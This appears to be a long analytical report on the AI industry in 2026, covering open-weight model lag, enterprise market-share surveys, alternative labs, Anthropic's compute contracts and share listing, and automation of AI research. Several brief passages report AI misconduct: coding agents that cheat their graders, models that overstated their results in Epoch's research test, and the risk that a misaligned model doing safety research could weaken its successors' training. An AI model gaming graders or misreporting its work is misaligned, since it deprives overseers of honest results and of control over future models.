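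The measured lag depends on the date, because it grows each day until someone releases better open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag has not shrunk steadily. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Closed developers may also reach a given score in private long before they sell the model, so the gap between the companies' best models is probably larger than measured.

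Open-weight models also lag further behind in some subjects. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months across general abilities since January. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that comparison.

American developers attribute part of this closeness to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fake accounts to collect Claude's outputs for distillation. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came mainly from its new network design, and several outside researchers told 赵 that distillation alone could not explain them. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argues that K3.1 Pro settles the matter, because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic and others had strengthened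 their defences. This supports Moonshot's account, but the company could have collected useful outputs earlier, and a model can benefit from distillation without depending on it.

### Who measured the market

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding tools by September 2026, 7.7 times as much as a year before. Spending on the frontier developers' coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, while spending on other companies' products grew 2.9 times, to about $10 billion. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the whole $24 billion to Claude Code and Codex. Gartner's estimate for April was less than a third of Menlo's total, and the difference may reflect both fast growth between the two dates and different definitions.

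Menlo combined its own market model with a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) presents the resulting totals as worldwide, which takes a good deal of extrapolation. Menlo also has money at stake, since it led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined another, according to *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (Gülen, 2025). When Menlo put OpenAI's market share at 27 percent in 2025, OpenAI disputed the figure and pointed to this investment. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, apparently from around the end of 2025, reports a survey that put OpenAI well ahead, but the survey was by a16z, another venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI.

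In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) compares several measures from companies that do not develop frontier models, including a survey by his own publication, VentureBeat.

| Measured by | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Businesses' spending on models they connect to their own software | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
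| a16z, around the end of 2025 | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| Ramp, August 2026 | US businesses on its payment platform that pay each developer | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 39.8% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Main agent platform at 162 companies | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |
| OpenRouter, week of 7 September 2026 | Spending through its service | OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for the first time since February 2024 |

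Ramp's figures leave out large companies that handle their payments elsewhere, and more than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States. VentureBeat's respondents volunteered, and the leader in its survey changed almost every time, from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI. Nobody can confidently say from these figures which company is ahead.

The growth in demand is much better established. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey of companies by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, and 31 percent said they were expanding their use of coding agents. Every developer could see this demand. Menlo says spending is concentrated in coding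 and chatbots because agents can easily act there and users can easily check the results, which means the technology also shaped what customers wanted to buy.

### How easily customers switch

On 13 May 2026, OpenAI offered businesses that switched from a rival tool two free months of Codex for new users. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) describes how Codex could search a programmer's computer for Claude Code's settings, instructions and up to 30 days of past sessions, and copy over whatever it could convert. Within hours of the offer, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50 percent until mid-July.

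The timing was good for OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* reported in April that Claude users were facing tighter limits and outages because Anthropic was short of computing power. Some had also found Claude Code missing from the $20 plan, a change Anthropic called a limited test.

Business customers have changed suppliers before. According to Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50 to 34 percent in a year while Anthropic's doubled to 24 percent, partly because some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rojas, however, argues that switching becomes harder once a team has fitted its tests and reviews around one model. OpenAI's offer partly supports both views. Its import tool makes switching easier, but OpenAI probably would not have given away two months of a popular product if customers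 already switched freely.

岳 reports that American companies paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Open-weight models handled 19 percent of the tokens. For every 100 million tokens, companies paid 19 × $0.13 = $2.47 for open-weight models and 81 × $0.70 = $56.70 for closed ones, so about 4 percent of spending went to open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of open-weight spending, and Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent.

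Few companies would pay five times as much for closed models if open ones were interchangeable with them. The price gap is smaller among top models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Kimi costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and that it scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5.

A small advantage can still justify double the price. In the earlier example, a programming task would cost $300 of a programmer's time and uses $10 of compute. A model at half the price saves $5 per attempt, but each extra percentage point of success is worth $3, so the more expensive model is the better buy if it succeeds even two percentage points more often. Buyers who calculate like this will pay well for the best model and switch when another overtakes it. This protects developers from the price war Hotelling's critics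 would predict, at least while one of them is ahead, and gives each a strong reason to release its next improvement quickly.

Some developers now sell access to their rivals' models. Google's Gemini Agent can hand difficult tasks to Claude, and the day before Google presented it, Musk said that xAI's Grok Bot would choose among models that include Claude. Outside developers discovered within a day that Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An agent's maker can evidently replace the model inside it fairly easily. Yet Google and xAI both train their own models at great expense and wanted Claude too, so they can't have thought theirs were full substitutes. Google explained its decision by saying that the strongest model may come from a different company every few months.

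## Companies that took another course, 2024 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Mira Murati was its chief technology officer, and Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. All three left in 2024 or 2025 and started companies with other plans. They knew the evidence for scaling as well as anyone who stayed, so understanding the technical facts can't have been enough to make everyone adopt the shared strategy.

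### Research before products

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe AI far more capable than people and to release nothing until it was finished. In an interview summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected more data and computing to keep improving models, but not to produce another leap like the last decade's. He thought current models were much worse than people at applying what they had learned to new situations. According to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026), he would prefer a learning method closer to the brain's. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell how much its method differs from other companies'.

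SSI, which had no product or revenue, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites press reports that put the sum at $5 billion, and adds that SSI's computing power is due to grow tenfold within a year. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling and could now scale it. So he objects to scaling today's models but still expects his own method to need a lot of compute.

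Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that SSI had more than 50 employees and that some investors were thought to be pressing for a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, had said SSI was about to release its first model, but it appears not to have done so by early December.

That month, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that he had been trying an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心 connected this to SSI, in which a16z has invested, but Casado may have meant a model from another start-up, TypeSafe AI, which launched its first model about three weeks after his post. Since the post, a16z has also led a funding round at TypeSafe AI, and Casado has joined its board.

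### Other things to sell to businesses

Daws (2026), in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*, describes TypeSafe's founder as a co-inventor of ChatGPT. TypeSafe's model, Jev, makes decisions inside other software. For example, a shop's program might use such a model to decide whether to approve a refund. In October the company raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) also claims a third of the 500 largest American companies as users, but the wording could include companies that are only trying Jev out. TypeSafe advertises a different kind of model, but it still sells automation to businesses.

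By contrast, Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, uses an ordinary research method to make a less ordinary product. It says it aims to build AI that extends human will and judgment. In June 2026, at her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks and previewed "interaction models", which are meant for working closely with people (Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The company's main service, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples.

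Its first model, Inkling, came out in July with open weights. Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. At six operations per active weight per token, that makes

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

about what Anthropic told investors in 2023 that its next model would need. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to write code and to work as an agent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) admits that it is "not the strongest overall model available today".

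The gap was modest on at least one test, in which people compared web applications without knowing which model had built them. Inkling scored 1257, compared with 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1333 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Claude's application to Inkling's about 61 percent of the time.

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025. On 5 November 2026 it announced Inkling 2 Small, a model designed to give better results after customers train it themselves (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*). It was also in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Thinking Machines' customers can alter and keep the model, whereas Anthropic's customers pay to use one that Anthropic controls. Many Thinking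 Machines customers will presumably use the model to build agents.

### World models

LeCun disagrees with the frontier developers about the method itself. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is based in Paris and works on world models, which predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. He considers language models useful, but in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026) he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

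LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. A large language model trains on a similar number of bytes of text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. One objection is that most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before, so a byte of vision contains much less information than a byte of text. LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition, because it makes the next moment predictable.

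His preferred design, called JEPA, predicts a summary of a later image rather than every pixel. One network reduces an image to a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a proposed action, and predicts the list for a later image. Training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the one computed from the actual image, so the lists can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. Giving every image the same list would also bring this distance to zero, but the model would learn nothing useful, so designers add a rule that keeps the lists varied. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to its goal.

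According to VentureBeat, LeCun argues that such a system is controllable because it can only accomplish the goals people give it. That would not protect anyone from a badly chosen goal. Coding agents that cheat their graders are also doing what their training rewarded.

In May, researchers close to LeCun released papers that supported the training method but found that current models still break easily, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)). That money would cover only about 25 days of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for compute.

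AMI has a partnership with the health software company Nabla and has looked at manufacturing and biomedicine. In September one of its vice-presidents, Michael Rabbat, said it was still in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article). World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, is further along. Its Marble system creates three-dimensional scenes that people can explore, though the company has so far mostly shown demonstrations for games, film effects and robotics.

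### Differences inside the large companies

*From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta also work on world models. Google's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user move around in it. One attraction of world models is that they could supply practice data for robots, which is expensive to collect in real buildings and ought to be cheap to collect in simulated ones, as *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* explains. DeepMind also wants to train agents in such worlds. World models are a different research method, but they serve the same long-term goal as the rest of Google's work.

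Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses successors of AlphaFold to design drugs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply their general models to science.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, has different buyers from the office agents. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can shop, send email and arrange trips. Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure overstates regular use because it includes people who tried Muse once and left. Still, 凤凰网 notes that Muse became one of the year's most talked-about agents even though its underlying model does not lead the rankings.

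OpenAI's Dots do much the same errands as Meta's Muse. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive plans in September, within weeks of Muse, and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Because the launches were so close together, each company had probably started work before seeing the other's product. High wages explain these agents less well than they explain Claude Code, because an employer can pay for an agent out of the salary it saves, while a family that uses one to book holidays saves no salary.

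Advertising is an obvious way to pay for such a service, and Google and Meta get most of their revenue from it. OpenAI's advertising passed $1 billion in annualized revenue after about 200 days, roughly 2 percent of the company's total. Anthropic, however, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Businesses, just over half; the rest mostly consumers | Mostly rented | Best models closed, some smaller ones open |
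| Anthropic | Businesses | Mostly rented | Closed |
| Google | Advertising | Its own chips and data centres | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Advertising | Its own data centres, plus rented capacity | Llama open, Muse Spark closed at launch |
| Thinking Machines | Businesses that adapt its models | Rented | Open |
| SSI | None | Mainly Google's chips until the Nvidia deal | Nothing released |

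Releasing open weights changes a company's product more than its research, since Inkling and Moonshot's Kimi are large language models like the closed ones. Owning chips does not change a company's method, product or goal, but it affects how long the company can afford to take a different course.

For years, advertising revenue let Meta fund a bet on virtual reality and related devices that none of its AI rivals made on the same scale. It had spent close to $100 billion by March 2026, when Evans wrote that Meta was giving the project lower priority because it was looking for cash for AI. Meta had also just agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $27 billion over five years. Despite its advertising revenue, the cost of compute pushed Meta towards what its rivals were doing.

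### Choice or delay

SSI and AMI are the best evidence that the shared strategy is a choice. Both rejected the usual product and method, yet investors gave them billions. SSI also reportedly refused a takeover offer from Meta. But few people could follow their example. Sutskever and LeCun were already famous, and an unknown researcher with the same ideas would have struggled to raise $1 billion before having anything to show.

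The investors' behaviour fits the earlier example, in which a firm that moved alone to the less promising project lost 2.5 and its rival gained 17.5. No firm would move for its rival's benefit, but an investor with equal stakes in both would want one of them to move, because together they would gain 15. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, SSI and TypeSafe. Nvidia has invested in SSI, AMI and Thinking Machines, and it also has a simpler motive, which is to sell processors. Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's investment on them.

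The other reading is that companies without large sales fall behind the frontier or eventually start selling agents. Thinking Machines fits this best, since it trained its first model for coding and agent work, and the model was still behind the leading ones. But the company was never at the frontier, so taking a different course did not make it fall behind. TypeSafe fits only in what it sells. DeepSeek is a counterexample, at least for early 2025, when it matched OpenAI's o1 with funding from a hedge fund and little revenue from customers.

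LeCun's departure suggests how both readings could be partly right. At Meta, he was a prominent opponent of the method the company was spending most on. When he left, Meta became more like its rivals, and the field as a whole became more varied. Sutskever's departure from OpenAI had a similar effect. If people who disagree tend to leave, the large companies can converge even while new methods attract money elsewhere. A success at AMI would then not prove that Meta could have taken the same course.

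It is too early to classify SSI, AMI or TypeSafe with any confidence. SSI has no public model, AMI is about a year old, and TypeSafe's Jev has been on sale for less than three months. SSI's first product will be especially informative, because a coding agent, even one built by a new method, would be the kind of product the company was founded to avoid.

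## 2026: compute contracts, share listings and the plan to automate AI research

SSI can go for years without a product because investors cover its costs, but Anthropic's costs have grown far too large for that. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the filing listed compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amendment a week later put the company's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

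Developers pay such bills with money from investors, who put in more when sales grow. They use some of the compute to serve customers and the rest to build their next model. If that model doesn't sell, investors have little reason to pay for the one after it.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic got about 28 times as much cash from investors as from its business. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $3.93 billion from operations, and Parekh reports $110.8 billion from financing. Investors were paying for growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the increase came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

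The company's net loss for the first half, $80.7 billion, is a poor guide to how the business was doing. About $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of those notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Operating results are more informative:

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
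|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, and lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even so, Anthropic needed much less compute per dollar of revenue than in early 2025, when it spent $2.51 to earn each dollar.

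OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15 percent amounts to a profit of about $2.5 billion, though the two companies may exclude different costs. The revenue gap is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI apparently does not, according to Axios.

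### Dividing the chips and raising the money

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how it divides its compute. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion was compute, almost three quarters of the total went elsewhere, presumably mostly to research and training.

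A developer earns money immediately from chips that serve customers, but earns nothing from chips used for research until the next model goes on sale. If it neglects research, though, it will lose the customers who switch to whichever model is best. When demand jumps, it must either take chips from its researchers or quickly rent more, which is how Anthropic ended up paying for so much short-term compute.

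Share listings raise money for both uses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the contest to list first as part of a larger contest for computing power. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June and raised $85.7 billion. Anthropic later priced its shares at $83, which would raise about $68.5 billion and value the company at more than $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has filed confidentially and will probably list in 2027.

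Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic's share offering, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That is 38 percent of the total. All four supply Anthropic with chips or cloud services, so some of their money will return to them as payment for those supplies. DiMaggio and Powell would expect companies that depend on the same investors to become more alike, but Nvidia has also backed SSI and AMI, which don't sell agents.

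### Why it is costly to leave

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue. The last commitments run to 2045, but AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that nearly half the spending falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year until then. Another quarter of 47 percent growth would bring Anthropic's annualized revenue to about that level, though it also has to pay staff and other costs.

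Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under these contracts in the twelve months from the end of September. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects revenue of $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The lower figure would leave about $12 billion for everything else. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so even a bad year would not by itself bankrupt it.

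Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

Fixed compute contracts can make it unprofitable for a company to give up frontier research. In an invented example, a company has sales of $70 billion a year and spends $70 billion on compute, half for customers and half for research. If it stops the research, rivals will overtake its models and it will lose $20 billion in sales. If it paid only for the compute it used, it would also save $35 billion, leaving it $15 billion better off. With fixed contracts, it would save nothing on compute and be $20 billion worse off. To gain from stopping, it would have to rent out its idle research chips for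 more than $20 billion, or about 57 percent of what it pays for them.

SpaceX was able to rent out compute because Anthropic needed it. A developer that quit the race because demand had fallen would find it harder to rent out its compute, since its rivals would also have spare chips.

Suppliers have taken on some of this risk. In one $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the rent still owed, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic owed $100 and the chips sold for $50, Broadcom would pay $22.50 and the financiers would lose $27.50. Shao (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei wants 'a country of geniuses in a data center.'* that Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion.

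Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Shao that such guarantees can make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the system as a whole. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would have to pay out just as its chip sales were falling. Broadcom still had to offer support, according to Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, because Nvidia does the same for its large customers.

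About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or falls under contracts that a party can end early. Anthropic and SpaceX can each end their May 2026 agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic could therefore leave the agreement, but SpaceX, whose models compete with Claude, could also take the capacity back. The two companies have since expanded their dealings to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

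Anthropic has a similar problem with its other suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports its warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for chips first, or learn about Anthropic's business from the compute it orders. All three also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic's response is to lease chips itself and install them in data centres that partners run for it. Once those data centres open, it expects to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper capacity, but the leases also add to the bills it must pay even in a bad year.

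Public shareholders will have little power to stop Anthropic from changing course. A single share that the founders control carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Its suppliers and landlords have no such duty, so if Anthropic decided to train fewer models, several years of rent on unused chips would be a bigger obstacle than a shareholder vote.

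The cost of the compute contracts better explains why developers stay with the strategy than why they chose it. Anthropic was planning a coding assistant in 2021 and telling investors about general automation in 2023, long before it signed these contracts.

### Why research is itself a target

The size of the computing bill also gives developers a reason to automate their own work. A method that let Anthropic do the same computing with 10 percent fewer chips would have saved it nearly $1 billion in the third quarter. Much AI research consists of writing code, running it and measuring whether a model has become faster or more accurate, and agents can already do a good deal of this work. Developers can try the results with their own staff, as they do with coding agents. If an agent succeeds, they get a better model to sell and a cheaper way to build the next one.

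Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. This is his paraphrase, and companies include warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic clearly treats automated research as a near-term possibility. In the November amendment, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That definition comes from its safety framework, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

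In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely at these goals.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) is the fullest account of automation inside a frontier developer. It compares several kinds of work over time.

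| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code added to Anthropic's main codebase | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

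The first measure is the least useful, because a company could let Claude write nearly all its code and still depend on people for every important decision. Anthropic also found that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Infobae, the October filing put the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If this is the same measure, the amount of code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months, and useful work is unlikely to have grown nearly that fast.

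The speed-up test is more informative because it keeps the task the same. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing the result. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The multiple depends on how slow the starting code was, so a 52-fold speed-up on this test does not imply the same gain in real training runs. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows a very large improvement within a year.

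Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The 64 percent in the table therefore comes from moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had done badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was good, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

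Anthropic also let a group of agents work from start to finish on the research problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reached when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. Their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which is a quarter of the average rate Mercor quotes for its human experts.

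However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Agents do best on verifiable tasks like this one. A project with no agreed score would be a harder test of whether they can do research.

In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those ratings overstated Claude's role, the percentages would be too high, but the bias would have to have changed between February and August to produce the rise.

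The part of a job that isn't automated also limits how much faster the whole job can get, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose agents take over 90 percent of the work and do it ten times as fast. The remaining 10 percent takes as long as before, so the job takes 0.10 + 0.90/10 = 0.19 of the original time, a speedup of about 5.3 times. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the job more than ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

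If engineers let Claude check more of the code, they may miss more of what goes wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with the wrong aims could then introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors.

### Tests from outside the company

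METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

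If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is about how long many pieces of AI research take. But if a model succeeds half the time, someone still has to tell its successes from its failures, and checking a research result is much harder than running a set of tests.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested a more creative part of AI research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their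 results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

These scores are very different from the 97 percent in Anthropic's experiment, partly because Anthropic's agents were compared with what two people had achieved in a week, whereas Epoch's models had to match an idea that had already outperformed other human ideas. Favaro and Clark point out that most research is not that inventive. They argue that AI usually advances when people make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. On that view, a model could automate much of the work without having an original idea.

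Altman did not set a test for OpenAI's September goal, so whether the company met it depends on what an intern is supposed to do. If an intern runs experiments that someone else has specified, METR's results suggest that OpenAI's models were good enough by then. Epoch's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence against the company having met the goal if an intern must be able to develop a useful new method.

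### Where the value lies

Developers who want an automated researcher usually assume that it would be worth more than any other agent they could build. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research has historically accounted for a modest part of economic growth, and that AI will add more by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its output on research and development, while workers' pay makes up more than half.

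They also argued that besides thinking, researchers handle equipment, manage people and deal with whatever goes wrong, so an AI that could fully replace them could probably replace most other workers too. By then, broad automation would already be well under way. Both men soon left to help found Mechanize, the seller of training tasks, so they now have a commercial interest in being right.

Spending is an imperfect measure of what research is worth, because other companies can use a discovery without paying for it. Unlike most research, AI research also improves the tool that does the research. This feedback is the strongest reason to expect AI research to decide the race.

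Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double the ability of its models, and each further doubling needs 50 percent more work than the one before. If each doubling makes research twice as fast, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third less than 7, and progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling makes research only 25 percent faster, the second takes 14.4 months and the third about 17. A small early lead could become enormous in the first case and would matter much less in the second.

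Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Experiments need chips, and a better research agent cannot make a chip compute faster, which favours the second case. But the agent may choose better experiments or find ways to run them with less computing, as Claude did with the small training program.

Erdil and Barnett could be right about the economy even if research automation decides which developer wins. The company with the best automated researcher might use it to build the best office agent, then earn most of its money from office work. If chips turn out to limit research, sales would instead give a developer the advantage in research, because the one with the most customers could afford the most experiments. Either way, Anthropic has to pay its suppliers about $70 billion by next September, and for now that money has to come from customers and investors.

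## 2023 to mid-2026: safety commitments under competition

A developer that delays a finished model for a month of safety tests still pays for its chips and may lose some customers to a rival's newer model. Critics of the AI companies conclude that competition makes each company cut safety work it would otherwise do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a successful and careful company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top".

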